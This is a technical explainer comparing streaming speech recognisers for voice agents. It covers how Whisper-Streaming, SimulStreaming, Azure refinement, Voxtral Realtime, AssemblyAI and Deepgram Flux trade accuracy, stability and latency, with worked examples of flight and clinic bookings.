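As in the restaurant call, a wrong number does more harm than a missing small word. If the recogniser writes "five" for "four", the agent books the wrong slot and the patient turns up an hour early. If it gets "Nguyen" wrong, the agent may not find the appointment.

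Names are hard to transcribe, and mistakes in them can have serious consequences. Microsoft AI describes transcribing names and acronyms correctly as "very challenging", and its streaming model lacks the keyword biasing that helps the batch model with them. Suppose a recogniser gets each of the eleven ordinary words in this request wrong 1% of the time and the doctor's name wrong 19% of the time. Its word error rate on the request is (11 × 1% + 19%) / 12, or 2.5%. A clinic that saw only that average might expect a wrong name in one of every forty calls, but the name would be wrong in about one of every five.

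### What the score leaves out

AA-WER Streaming doesn't measure how soon each word appears or how likely it is to change, and both matter for an agent that starts work before the speaker finishes a sentence. For applications that use partial text in real time, AssemblyAI's *Evaluating Streaming STT models for Voice Agents* recommends measuring "emission latency", the time from when someone speaks a word to when the recogniser returns it. Developers would also need to measure how often the words change. AssemblyAI, which sells a recogniser itself, warns against relying on the time to the first piece of text, because some providers send text before anyone has spoken to improve that figure.

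The test covers only English, one of the 60 languages the streaming model supports. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of more than 60 speech recognisers, found that speech recognition tests still focused on short English recordings.

The test also doesn't check whether an agent does what the caller asked. In one AA-AgentTalk recording, a caller begins an account number with "A A C", says "excuse me", and starts again with "A C C". A recogniser that transcribes both versions gets full marks, even if the agent then looks up the account that begins with "A A C".

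## Whisper-Streaming and Azure Speech: correcting text already shown

A recogniser that sends text early needs a rule for when to change words it has already sent. Microsoft has not published the rule that MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming follows. The rules of two other systems are public, though they are not evidence of how the new model works. Whisper-Streaming, a research program from 2023, holds each word back until it seems settled and then never changes it. Azure Speech has an option that shows words immediately and can replace any of them when the speaker pauses.

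### Fixing the words on which two attempts agree

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a batch recogniser that takes up to 30 seconds of audio at a time. Some developers got live text from it by repeatedly recording and transcribing 30 seconds of audio. This delayed the text and could split a word between two recordings. *Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System* (Macháček, Dabre and Bojar, 2023) describes a system that instead runs Whisper repeatedly on a growing stretch of audio.

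Each attempt starts from the beginning of the current sentence, so its text can differ from the previous attempt's. Whisper-Streaming compares the two latest attempts word by word and finalizes everything before the first difference. The table shows how this might work for a traveller who says "I want to fly to Austin on Friday".

| Attempt | Whisper's text | Words newly fixed | Words still open |
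|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I want to fly to Boston | None | I want to fly to Boston |
| 2 | I want to fly to Austin on | I want to fly to | Austin on |
| 3 | I want to fly to Austin on Friday | Austin on | Friday |
| 4 | I want to fly to Austin on Friday | Friday | None |

The first attempt has no earlier attempt to compare with, so the program confirms no words. The second matches the first up to the city, which confirms "I want to fly to". The third repeats "Austin on", which confirms those two words. Whisper-Streaming outputs only confirmed words, so an agent that reads its output never receives "Boston". An application that also displayed unconfirmed words would show "Boston" until the second attempt replaced it with "Austin".

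The last word needs an attempt that runs after the traveller has stopped speaking. *WhisperFlow* (2024), which describes another system with the same rule, divides a word's delay into the wait for the next attempt to start and at least two rounds of processing. Unless the application signals that the speech is over, the final word of a request, such as the day of the booking in the restaurant call, is delayed by both the wait and the processing while no one is speaking.

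Two attempts can also contain the same mistake. If the second attempt had repeated "Boston", the program would have made it final. Whisper might get "Austin" right when it transcribes the whole sentence again on the third attempt, but the program ignores later changes to final words. Macháček and colleagues accept this because such changes often make little difference to the meaning. That is reasonable for captions of a speech, but a flight search depends on getting the city right.

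Requiring three matching attempts would catch more of these mistakes but add another round of delay. The winning team in a 2022 speech-translation competition compared several rules and found that requiring two attempts to agree worked best.

### What agreement costs in delay

Macháček and colleagues tested the program on recordings from the European Parliament, which included five hours of original English speeches. They measured the average time between a speaker saying a word and the program outputting it. They also simulated a computer that runs Whisper instantly, which isolates the delay caused by the rule.

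| Minimum new audio per attempt | Word error rate | Average delay | Delay with instant computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8.5% | 3.27 s | 1.02 s |
| 1 s | 8.1% | 3.62 s | 1.91 s |
| 2 s | 8.0% | 5.45 s | 3.73 s |

Whisper had an error rate of 7.9% when it was given each whole recording in advance. Live transcription with half-second pieces added only 0.6 percentage points, or about one extra error in every 170 words. The paper's headline delay of 3.3 seconds matches this setting. The paper measures its delays from each word, while Artificial Analysis measured its 0.13 seconds for Microsoft's new model from the end of speech, so the figures aren't comparable.

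An average delay of 3.27 s is still too long for most conversations. At 150 words a minute, the traveller takes 3.2 s to say the whole request, so the program would typically finalize the first word at about the time the traveller finished speaking.

Computing takes 2.25 of those 3.27 seconds, and a faster processor would shorten that part. The remaining second is about twice the length of a piece, as expected, because the rule needs two attempts. Shorter pieces reduce this delay but give Whisper less new audio each time.

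Faster computing could also make the text less accurate. With instant computing, half-second pieces gave an error rate of 9.7% instead of 8.5%. This is probably because when a slower computer takes more than half a second on one attempt, its next attempt covers all the audio that arrived in the meantime. A developer who installs a faster processor might need to lengthen the pieces to keep the same accuracy.

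The delay also grows when Whisper is uncertain, because successive attempts take longer to agree. With one-second pieces, the delay averaged 4.4 seconds for German and 4.8 seconds for Czech, both spoken by interpreters. The rule sets no maximum delay, so a caller on a noisy line might wait longer than one with a clear voice, a difference that can't be seen in an average.

### One attempt instead of two

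Two years later, Macháček and Polák (2025) described a successor called SimulStreaming in *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models*. For speech, it replaces the agreement rule with AlignAtt, which other researchers had developed and which lets the program finalize a word after a single attempt.

As Whisper writes each word, it gives some moments in the audio more weight than others. The moment with the most weight is usually when the speaker said the word. If that moment is too close to the end of the audio received so far, AlignAtt stops the transcription, because the speaker may still be in the middle of the word. In the traveller's first attempt, Whisper would write "I want to fly to" and stop at the half-heard city. The program could treat those five words as final without waiting for a second attempt to repeat them.

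SimulStreaming also uses less computation than Whisper-Streaming. When a new piece of audio arrives, Whisper still processes the stored audio, but it continues writing from the fixed text instead of writing out the sentence from the beginning each time, as Whisper-Streaming does.

On English conference talks, SimulStreaming had an average delay of 494 ms and an error rate of 14.2% at its fastest setting. The error rate fell to 13.1% with a delay of 754 ms, but only to 12.7% with a delay of 2,143 ms. These delays exclude computing time. The error rates look high partly because the scoring counted differences in style as errors, such as a numeral in place of a spelled-out number. Names and acronyms were wrong more often when the pieces of audio were short.

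With half-second pieces of audio, SimulStreaming's delay was about a second. That is close to Whisper-Streaming's delay with computing time ignored, though the recordings were different. SimulStreaming's faster results came from pieces as short as 0.05 seconds. Whisper-Streaming would struggle with pieces that short because it would have to transcribe the sentence from the beginning up to 20 times a second.

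The safety margin at the end of the audio, which ranged from 80 to 500 ms in the English tests, protects against half-heard words but not against words that only make sense later. In the earlier "from Austin to Boston" request, the caller took 800 ms to say "to Boston". With short pieces of audio, SimulStreaming could finalize the wrong first city during that time, and it would not go back to correct it.

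Developers who adopt the new rule may also lose the early guesses. The release note *New SimulStreaming backend for transcription*, for the live-transcription program WhisperLiveKit, reports speeds up to five times higher with Whisper's smallest model. But in that release, the program could not preview text that might still change when it used SimulStreaming. An agent would receive "I want to fly to" and then nothing until the city was final.

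### A second recogniser for the final text

Azure Speech's Post-Stream Refinement, which Microsoft introduced on 30 April 2026, gives two recognisers the same audio. The first sends partial transcripts while the person speaks, and the second works alongside it to produce the final transcript. According to Microsoft's *Change post-processing option*, the refinement changes only the final result for each segment, not the partial transcripts.

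The second recogniser is more powerful and can use a wider stretch of audio, including words the speaker had not yet said when the first recogniser sent its guess. For example, if a patient says "I'm seeing Doctor Nguyen, that's N G U Y E N", the first recogniser has to transcribe the name before the patient spells it, and might write "Win". The second recogniser can also use the spelling. According to SolarRezaei, the extra context helps with uncommon names, changes of language in the middle of a sentence, punctuation, and early words whose meaning depends on later ones.

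In Microsoft's internal tests and trials with partners, refinement reduced token errors by a "double-digit" percentage compared with ordinary live transcription. *For the first time, real-time transcription goes multilingual*, thenote.app's summary of Microsoft's July announcement of a multilingual version, puts the average reduction in word errors at about 10%. That would lower a 5% error rate to 4.5%, which is one fewer error in every 200 words, or in every twenty requests if callers use ten words each time.

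The gain on such short requests may well be smaller than that, because a reply such as "the ninth" gives the second recogniser hardly any extra context. Microsoft found the largest improvements in long utterances and multilingual speech, where the second recogniser has the most extra context to use.

The second recogniser delays the final transcript. The service waits for silence before it ends a segment, and Microsoft's *Get speech recognition results* explains that no final result arrives until then. The second recogniser runs during the speech, so it adds to the wait only if it still has work to finish. The April announcement promised no trade-off for users, but thenote.app's *Post-Stream Refinement is now generally available in Microsoft Foundry*, which summarises the July release of the single-language version, mentions a slight increase in the delay of the final segment.

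Microsoft later removed the second recogniser from the multilingual version because of this wait. *Native real-time multilingual transcription is now generally available, and faster* (Microsoft, 10 November 2026) describes a single streaming model that typically returns final results in about 100 ms. Microsoft has not published the earlier delay, so the time saved is unknown. The single-language version still uses two recognisers, perhaps because many of its customers want transcripts for search or legal records and can wait a little longer for better text.

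Unlike MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, the November version labels speakers and accepts a list of up to 200 names or terms to favour. A clinic that needs live transcripts with its doctors' names spelled correctly might reasonably try this service before the higher-ranked model. Microsoft describes the November version's engine only as an "LLM Speech streaming model".

Refinement does little to help an agent that starts work before the caller finishes, because the partial transcripts still come from the first recogniser and contain the same mistakes. When the segment ends, the second recogniser may replace "Win" with "Nguyen", and an agent that has already looked up Doctor Win has to search again. A more accurate final transcript can therefore differ more often from the partial ones, and the differences appear just as the agent is about to answer.

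### Counting the words that change

Word error rate doesn't measure any of these changes. In *Analyzing the Quality and Stability of a Streaming End-to-End On-Device Speech Recognizer* (2020), Shangguan, Knister and colleagues proposed two measures of how much the text changes during recognition. They developed the measures at Google for a recogniser that runs on a phone.

The first is the unstable partial word ratio:

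UPWR = unstable words / words in the final transcript

When a new partial transcript changes a word, that word and every word after it in the old version count as unstable. The second measure, the unstable partial segment ratio, is the average number of revised partial transcripts per utterance.

If an application displayed all of Whisper's attempts in the traveller's example, the only change would be from "Boston" to "Austin". "Boston" was the last word of the first attempt, so one word is unstable. The final transcript has eight words:

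UPWR = 1 / 8 = 0.125

If the recogniser had instead shown "I want to fly to Boston on Friday" before changing the city, "Boston", "on" and "Friday" would all count, making UPWR 3/8, or 0.375. The number of revisions would be the same and the final word error rate would still be zero, but an agent would have had much longer to search for flights to the wrong city.

UPWR can be higher than the share of words that change, because it counts "on" and "Friday" even though they stay the same. It can also count one word several times if the recogniser keeps revising it. In an invented example from Shangguan and colleagues, a nine-word sentence has 11 unstable words, a ratio of 1.22.

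Whisper-Streaming's output has a UPWR of zero because the program never changes a fixed word. The ratio would still be zero if the program had fixed "Boston". A recogniser can be perfectly stable by never correcting its mistakes, so stability and accuracy need separate scores.

Under an older definition, which is closer to what an agent needs to know, a partial transcript is stable only if the final transcript begins with exactly the same words. Of the three different texts in the traveller's example, "I want to fly to Boston" fails this test and the other two pass. A developer could calculate the share of partial transcripts that pass over thousands of calls to get a rough estimate of how often one is safe to use.

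The Google team also found that a more accurate recogniser can be less stable. Training their model on speech from more varied sources reduced its word error rate from 4.3% to 4.0% but raised UPWR from 0.21 to 0.37. The sources followed different conventions for capital letters and punctuation, and the model switched between them during transcription. Making the formats consistent and giving the model the source type as an input lowered the error rate to 3.6% and UPWR to 0.14.

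In one version of Google's model, 47.6% of revisions changed only the formatting. Capitalization accounted for 24.7% of all revisions and punctuation or spacing for 21.2%, while a few changed numbers, such as "eight" becoming "800". Most of these changes would not affect a flight search, so a developer who wants to know how often revisions will mislead an agent should convert the text to lower case and remove punctuation before counting. The other 52.4% of revisions came mostly from words the speaker had not finished, as when the model wrote "my open" before "my opinion".

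These figures come from a six-year-old model, and newer systems may behave differently. In its announcements of Post-Stream Refinement, Microsoft reports how many errors the feature removes, but not how many words change between the partial and final transcripts.

### Fewer changes or earlier text

The simplest way to reduce changes is to send partial transcripts less often. When Shangguan and colleagues increased the interval between them from 50 to 200 ms, UPWR fell from 0.14 to 0.04. Words appeared 75 ms later on average, and the final error rate stayed at 3.6%. Many wrong guesses last only a moment, so the recogniser often corrects them before the next update.

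A 75 ms delay is worthwhile for captions because it removes ten unstable words for every hundred in the final text, and few readers would notice it. Longer intervals brought smaller and smaller improvements, because the mistakes that remained after a short wait needed more speech to correct.

The Google team also tried estimating how likely each word was to stay the same and withholding the doubtful ones. This made the text more stable but raised the average time before a word appeared, measured from the start of the utterance, from 1,243 to 1,474 ms. The estimate depended partly on how long a word had gone unchanged, so words at the beginning of an utterance were rated doubtful because they were new.

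AWS's stabilisation option instead allows only the last few words of a partial transcript to change. The finished transcript then arrives sooner, but it may be less accurate because the recogniser can no longer use later words to correct earlier ones. Mistral's Voxtral Realtime avoids revisions altogether by waiting a set time before it writes each word.

*WhisperPipe* (2026) criticises the fixed two-attempt rule because the best balance between delay and stability varies with the sound conditions. The rule applies the same test to a word spoken clearly in a quiet room and one spoken beside a busy road. More flexible rules could finalise the first word sooner and wait longer for the second, if the recogniser can distinguish the two cases.

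How long it is worth waiting depends on whether a person or a program will use the text. Changing words distract people reading captions and, as Shangguan and colleagues note, can make it harder for someone to keep speaking while watching the screen. But a reader who sees "Boston" become "Austin" understands the correction. A program that has already sent "Boston" to a flight search has to search again, which uses some of the time the early text saved. Whether the first search does other harm depends on the tool.

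An agent can show captions immediately and apply its own agreement rule only to the few words that a tool will use. For example, it could search for flights only after the city has stayed the same for 300 ms. This works with any recogniser that sends partial transcripts, even if its method is secret. The rule should measure time instead of counting matching messages, because two messages 50 ms apart are based on almost the same audio and will often repeat the same mistake. The traveller takes about 800 ms to say "on Friday" after naming the city, so an agent that waits 300 ms can still start searching half a second before the request ends.

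## Voxtral Realtime: a set delay before each word

Some recognisers never correct their text, because they wait for a little more speech before they write each word. The French company Mistral released one of them, Voxtral Realtime, in February 2026 and lets anyone download it. Developers using it set how long it waits. The paper *Voxtral Realtime* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and reports its accuracy at several delays.

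### One token for every 80 ms of sound

Voxtral Realtime has three parts. An audio encoder produces one set of numbers for every 20 ms of sound. It uses only sound that has already arrived, unlike the bidirectional encoder in Microsoft's first batch model. Mistral trained its encoder from scratch with this restriction because encoders trained on whole recordings lose accuracy on live speech, where the later sound is missing. A small adapter then merges every four sets of numbers into one, which covers 80 ms. Finally, a decoder writes the text. Mistral built the decoder from one of its text models, so it could already predict well which words tend to follow which.

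The decoder takes one step for every 80 ms of audio. At each step, it combines the newest audio with the last token it produced, then outputs exactly one new token. Ten seconds of audio therefore always produce 125 tokens, and this fixed rate keeps the text aligned with the audio. Many of these are waiting tokens, which add no text. Once a word has ended and the set delay has passed, the decoder outputs a token that marks the start of the word, then the word itself in one or more tokens.

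Suppose a traveller finishes saying "Austin" at 2,400 ms and the delay is 480 ms. The decoder can output the word-start token at 2,880 ms. If it writes the name in two pieces, "Aus" follows at 2,960 ms and "tin" at 3,040 ms.

Mistral taught the decoder this timing using recordings with a known time for each word, from which it worked out the token the decoder should produce at every step. When several words were due at the same step, Mistral put one word-start token before the whole group instead of one before each word. This kept longer stretches of ordinary text intact, and the model learned faster and made fewer errors.

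The model can't change text it has already sent. The decoder has no token for deleting or replacing a word, and each token it outputs becomes part of the input to the next step. The sample program in Mistral's *Realtime* documentation adds each new piece of text to the end of the transcript.

A word can still be incomplete when an agent reads it. If the decoder writes "fourteen" as "four" and then "teen", the transcript shows the wrong number for at least 80 ms, even though the decoder never revises text it has already written. An agent can avoid this mistake by ignoring the last word until the next one begins or the turn ends.

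### Choosing the delay

During training, Mistral picked delays at random between 80 and 2,400 ms, in steps of 80 ms. The model converts the delay into numbers that adjust the calculations in every layer of the decoder. This adds only 5 million parameters to a model of 4.4 billion. Mistral also tried adding the delay to the decoder's input and writing it into the text as a special token, but both versions learned more slowly and made more errors.

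One copy of the model can therefore serve both captions and phone agents, with a different delay for each. The default delay is 480 ms, according to *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602*, vLLM's guide to running the model. OpenAI also has a delay setting for live transcription, but its example uses the value "low" rather than a number of milliseconds.

The delay determines how much later speech can influence the choice of a word. In the earlier request to fly "from Austin to Boston", the caller took about 800 ms to say "to Boston". A decoder that writes the first city 480 ms after it ends has received only "to" and the start of "Boston". It might write "Boston" for both cities, and the mistake would be permanent. With a delay of 960 ms, it would receive all of "to Boston" before writing the first city. Even the longest setting wouldn't help with a surname that the caller spells out five seconds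 after saying it.

### Long calls

Voxtral Realtime processes each 80 ms piece of audio once and keeps the results, whereas Whisper-Streaming transcribes the current sentence again whenever more audio arrives. While Voxtral Realtime works on one piece, the server collects the next.

The encoder uses at most the last 15 seconds of audio, and the decoder uses at most its last 8,192 steps, or about 11 minutes. Older material drops out, so memory use stops growing during a long call. But by the end of a half-hour call, the decoder can no longer directly access a name the caller gave at the start.

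When Liu and colleagues put about 2.6 seconds of artificial silence before the first sound, the error rate on long English recordings fell from 10.98% to 7.73%. A developer who runs the downloaded model without the silence should expect more errors. The caller doesn't have to wait for this silence, because the model can process it all at once. Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra tokens give the decoder a stable starting point, but they did not test this.

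### What a longer delay buys

Liu and colleagues tested the model on ten collections of short English recordings and four of long ones. They also tested it on 13 languages from FLEURS and on 12 of those languages from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The table gives average word error rates, with errors counted by character instead of by word for Chinese and Japanese.

| Model and delay | Short English | Long English | FLEURS | Common Voice |
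|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Realtime, 240 ms | 9.95% | 9.29% | 10.80% | 19.22% |
| Voxtral Realtime, 480 ms | 8.47% | 7.73% | 8.72% | 15.24% |
| Voxtral Realtime, 960 ms | 7.94% | 7.13% | 7.70% | 11.99% |
| Voxtral Realtime, 2,400 ms | 7.72% | 6.93% | 6.73% | 10.47% |
| Scribe v2 Realtime (ElevenLabs) | 7.33% | 7.43% | 8.34% | 20.85% |
| Whisper (batch) | 8.39% | 7.97% | 8.23% | 14.25% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 (Mistral, batch) | 7.27% | 7.11% | 5.90% | 8.07% |

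Adding delay reduces errors most when the delay is short. On FLEURS, increasing the delay from 240 to 480 ms removes about two errors per hundred words. Increasing it to 960 ms removes about one more, and increasing it to 2,400 ms removes about one more again. Over these three steps, the word error rate falls by 0.87, 0.21 and 0.07 percentage points per 100 ms of added delay.

With a delay of 960 ms, Voxtral Realtime makes fewer errors than Whisper and Scribe on FLEURS, long English and Common Voice. On short English, which is closest to what a phone agent receives, Scribe makes fewer errors even when Voxtral Realtime's delay is 2,400 ms. The paper gives no delay for Scribe because companies define delay differently, so the table compares the two models only on accuracy.

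With a 960 ms delay, Voxtral Realtime has practically the same error rate as Mistral's own batch model on long English recordings, but it makes about 30% more errors on FLEURS.

A longer delay also helps some callers much more than others. For Spanish, raising the delay from 480 to 2,400 ms lowers the FLEURS error rate only from 3.31% to 2.71%. For Arabic, the rate falls from 22.53% to 14.71%, and most of that improvement comes after 960 ms. On CHiME-4, a collection of English recorded in noisy places, it falls from 15.00% to 12.18%, still above Whisper's 10.88%. An airline with many callers who speak Arabic or ring from the street might reasonably choose a longer delay than an airline whose callers speak Spanish from quiet rooms.

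Mistral adopted the set delay from Delayed Streams Modeling (DSM), an earlier system for writing text alongside sound. With a delay of 2,500 ms, an English DSM model had an error rate of 7.72% on the long recordings. Voxtral Realtime came within 0.01 percentage points of that rate with a delay of 480 ms, though it is a larger model.

### The wait is longer than the setting

Mistral published the model itself, so outsiders can measure its actual delay. In *Look Less, Hear Better*, Zheng (2026) measured the time between the speaker finishing each correctly transcribed word and the model finishing writing it.

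| Delay setting | Median wait | 95% of waits were below | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 0.77 s | 1.32 s | 12.67% |
| 240 ms | 0.93 s | 1.23 s | 9.57% |
| 480 ms | 1.17 s | 1.41 s | 8.31% |
| 960 ms | 1.65 s | 1.87 s | 7.77% |

The median wait is 0.69 s longer than the setting in every row. Zheng attributes the gap to delays in the decoder's output and to the further tokens it must produce before a word is settled, but does not measure the two causes separately. These waits count only the audio the model has used, so computing and network delays add to them.

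They probably explain why the first partial transcripts from Mistral's model did so much worse than its final ones in Artificial Analysis's June test. At 150 words a minute, a speaker says about three words in 1.17 s, so the last few words of each recording had most likely not been transcribed yet.

Part of the wait is unnecessary. Mistral's training made the decoder hold every word for the full delay, including words that were unmistakable before the speaker had finished them. Zheng retrained the decoder on English speech, first in the ordinary way and then by having it transcribe each recording several times and scoring the attempts. For an attempt that got enough words right, the score was:

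score = (1 − WER) − 0.01 × d

Here d is 0 for the fastest attempt at that recording and 1 for the slowest, so being fastest instead of slowest counted as much as lowering the word error rate by one percentage point.

At the 480 ms setting, retraining cut the median wait from 1.17 to 1.04 s and the error rate from 8.31% to 7.84%. At 80 ms, it barely changed the wait but cut the error rate from 12.67% to 8.76%. The ordinary training accounts for slightly less than half of that improvement, so the scoring did more than adapt the model to English recordings.

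Mistral kept the delay setting in the successor, Voxtral Transcribe Realtime 3. It also added built-in end-of-turn detection, which the February model lacks, according to Vision Agents, a toolkit for building agents. Developers set the delay once per session, according to Mistral's *Voice* documentation, so an agent can't lengthen it just while a caller reads out an account number. Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) notes that none of the new models can be downloaded, which rules out retraining like Zheng's.

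### Why 480 ms can't be compared with 100 ms

Microsoft's 100 ms to first text and 0.13 s final delay can't be compared directly with Voxtral Realtime's 480 ms, because the three figures are measured from different moments. The timeline applies published figures to an invented recording of a traveller saying "I want to fly to Austin on Friday" at 150 words a minute, so it is not a side-by-side test of the two models.

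| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The caller starts to speak |
| 100 ms | Microsoft's model sends its first text, if its figure counts from the first sound |
| 400 ms | The caller finishes "I" |
| 880 ms | Voxtral Realtime can start writing "I" |
| 2,400 ms | The caller finishes "Austin" |
| 2,880 ms | Voxtral Realtime can start writing "Austin" |
| 3,200 ms | The caller stops speaking |
| 3,330 ms | Microsoft's final transcript arrives, if the detector notices the silence at once |
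| 3,570 ms | Voxtral Realtime finishes writing "Austin", at Zheng's median wait |
| 4,370 ms | Voxtral Realtime finishes writing "Friday", at the same wait |

Voxtral Realtime's delay starts at the end of each word, while Microsoft's 0.13 s figure starts 800 ms after "Austin", when the model has already had plenty of time to identify the city.

The last row applies if the application keeps sending silence at normal speed. If it instead signals that the speech is over, the model could run the remaining steps as fast as the computer allows, and "Friday" might arrive much sooner.

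A fair comparison would require knowing when "Austin" first appears in each model's text and when it last changes. For Voxtral Realtime, these times are the same once the word is complete. Microsoft has published neither time for its model.

### Universal-Streaming

AssemblyAI made the commercial case for unchanging text when it launched its Universal-Streaming recogniser in June 2025. In *Introducing Universal-Streaming*, Prater (2025) argues that when recognisers can revise their text, developers must choose between using partial transcripts for speed and waiting for final ones for reliability. If every word is final when it arrives, an agent can start work on it straight away.

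AssemblyAI measured a median delay of 307 ms for Universal-Streaming, from the end of a word to its first appearance in the application, counting only correct words. One word in a hundred took longer than about a second. Zheng's measurements of Voxtral Realtime also start at the end of the word, and the median was 770 ms even at the shortest delay setting. Zheng used different recordings and measured until the whole word was written, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Universal-Streaming is faster. So a system can write text quickly without changing it later.

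According to AssemblyAI's *Universal Streaming* documentation, later messages do not overwrite earlier text, except to complete an unfinished last word, as when "Zac" becomes "Zack". The service marks that word as not final, so an agent can ignore it. Developers can also request a formatted copy at the end of the turn, with capitals, punctuation and the usual written forms of dates and phone numbers. A program that compares the two versions character by character will find differences even though the words are the same.

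AssemblyAI has since gone back to revisable text for its main models, probably to improve accuracy. The *Streaming WebSocket API* reference still lists Universal-Streaming, but the default is Universal-3.5 Pro, which resends the whole turn about every three seconds during long speech. AssemblyAI tells developers to replace the previous text with each new version instead of adding to it. *Universal-3 Pro Streaming Partial Transcripts and Turn Detection* explains that in the related Universal-3 Pro, the final transcript can differ from earlier ones because the model uses the whole turn to improve it.

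### Simpler software or a second chance

An agent is easier to build when the transcribed words don't change. The program adds new words to the end of the transcript and never has to cancel a flight search because "Boston" turned into "Austin". Faults are also easier to trace, since the finished transcript contains the same words that the agent acted on.

But a word that can't change can still be wrong. Prater warns of a recogniser that writes "Tuesday at 2:30" for "Thursday at 2:30" without anyone noticing, and unchanging text doesn't prevent that. A recogniser that can revise its text might correct the day when the caller adds "the tenth". Even if it doesn't settle on the right day, a word that keeps changing is a sign that the agent should ask the caller. Universal-Streaming gives each word a confidence score, which an agent could use for the same purpose.

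Revisable text also gives developers more choice, because captions can show it immediately while the agent waits until the words stop changing. A recogniser with a set delay needs two streams to do both. Mistral describes a program that sends the same audio to the February model twice, with delays of 240 and 2,400 ms. It displays the slower stream's text, followed by any words that only the faster stream has transcribed. Neither stream revises its own output, but the displayed text can change when the slower stream's words replace the faster stream's.

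On FLEURS, the slower stream makes over a third fewer errors than the faster one. An airline's agent could search for flights using the faster stream, then check the city against the slower stream before buying a ticket. The check would rarely keep the caller waiting, because the agent first has to read out the flights and get an answer, which takes longer than 2.4 seconds. But the airline would have to run or pay for two transcriptions of every call.

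## Deepgram Flux: starting a reply before the turn is confirmed over

A faster recogniser matters more to a caller who expects a quick answer, and people answer each other very quickly. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages and found that speakers of all ten tended to avoid both talking over each other and leaving a silence. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap before the answer to a yes-or-no question was 208 ms, ranging from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites later work on 24 languages that found an average gap of 59 ms.

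People can't think of an answer that fast. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, report that preparing a single word takes over 600 ms, so listeners must start planning while the other person is still talking. They also report that gaps of 700 ms or more tend to come before unwelcome answers. If callers judge agents as they judge people, a caller who asks whether a restaurant has a table on Friday and hears nothing for a second may expect a no.

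The evidence on slow agents is much coarser. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, had people in virtual reality talk to characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the experience worse, especially beyond 4 seconds. A filler such as "Hmm, let's see...", spoken with a thinking gesture, made the wait seem shorter, but a loading icon with a sound had no significant effect. Lavnikevich (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, played spoken answers to 34 people after 400 ms or 6 seconds. They tended to believe answers more often after the short delay. Lavnikevich had predicted that the effect would differ between simple and complex questions, but that difference was not statistically significant.

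Neither study compared delays that differed by only a few hundred milliseconds, which is about as much as a faster recogniser can save. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) reports that no standard defines the smallest difference in delay that callers notice, and sets a margin of 200 ms for its own comparison of phone agents.

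### Flux's signals

Deepgram's Flux, the fastest but least accurate of the recognisers compared earlier, also estimates how likely it is that the caller has finished, and sends the agent a signal when that estimate passes a threshold. Deepgram's *Optimize voice agent latency with Eager End of Turn* describes three signals:

- EagerEndOfTurn means that the caller has probably finished. The agent sends the text to its language model and starts drafting a reply.
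- TurnResumed means that the caller had not finished after all. The agent discards the draft.
- EndOfTurn confirms the end of the turn. The agent delivers the draft.

Deepgram's *Understanding the Flux STT state machine* gives the example of a customer who says "Hi I need to cancel my subscription please". The times in the example show how much audio Flux has processed.

| Time | Signal | Text | What the agent does |
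|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s | EagerEndOfTurn | Hi I need to cancel my subscription. | Starts a draft |
| 1.2 s | TurnResumed | Hi I need to cancel my subscription please | Discards it |
| 1.5 s | EagerEndOfTurn | Hi I need to cancel my subscription please. | Starts a new draft |
| 1.7 s | EndOfTurn | Hi I need to cancel my subscription please. | Delivers it |

The new draft has a head start of 200 ms. The times are probably illustrative, because the customer says the first seven words in less than 0.6 s, about five times normal speaking speed. The example also shows how easily a draft is lost, since the agent discards its work and starts again because of "please", which doesn't change the request.

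Flux guarantees that the text sent with EndOfTurn is identical to the text sent with the last EagerEndOfTurn. If a word changes after EagerEndOfTurn, Flux sends TurnResumed before EndOfTurn. The agent therefore doesn't have to compare the two texts before it uses a draft reply.

Developers choose the confidence thresholds. According to Deepgram's *End-of-turn detection parameters*, EndOfTurn normally requires a confidence of 0.7, but five seconds of silence end the turn at any confidence. EagerEndOfTurn is off until the developer gives it a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9. A lower threshold starts drafts sooner but produces more false starts.

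Deepgram says early drafting saves the last 100 to 200 ms of delay and needs 50 to 70% more language-model calls. If each turn would otherwise need one call, that means five to seven discarded drafts for every ten turns. Deepgram also claims a saving of "hundreds of milliseconds" on the same page, but the lower figure fits better with the rest of its documentation. *Migrating from Nova-3 to Flux STT* gives a median of about 260 ms for detecting the end of a turn, and a draft can't save more time than the wait it overlaps with. Deepgram advises most developers to use EndOfTurn alone.

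### A delay budget for one reply

How much a fast transcript helps depends on when the agent starts to use it. Suppose an agent detects silence at once but needs 500 ms of it to confirm that the caller has finished. Its language model then needs 400 ms to write the opening of a reply, and its synthesiser needs 150 ms to turn that into speech. The complete text arrives 130 ms after the caller stops with Microsoft's model and 490 ms after with xAI's Grok, based on their final delays in Artificial Analysis's test.

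| | Text after 130 ms | Text after 490 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits for confirmation | 500 + 400 + 150 = 1,050 ms | 500 + 400 + 150 = 1,050 ms |
| Agent starts early | 130 + 400 + 150 = 680 ms | 490 + 400 + 150 = 1,040 ms |

If the agent waits for confirmation, the faster recogniser doesn't make the reply any sooner, because both recognisers' text is ready before the agent uses it. Starting early saves 370 ms with the faster recogniser and 10 ms with the slower one. If the detector took 100 ms to register the silence, an early start would produce a reply at 780 ms with the faster recogniser and save no time with the slower one.

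In this budget, the time saved equals the confirmation time minus the time the text takes to arrive, so a slower language model doesn't increase it. With a model that needs 1,500 ms, the reply comes at 1,780 ms instead of 2,150 ms. The saving is still 370 ms, but it is a much smaller share of the wait. Deepgram recommends early drafting for agents with slow language models, but callers to those agents will notice the saving least.

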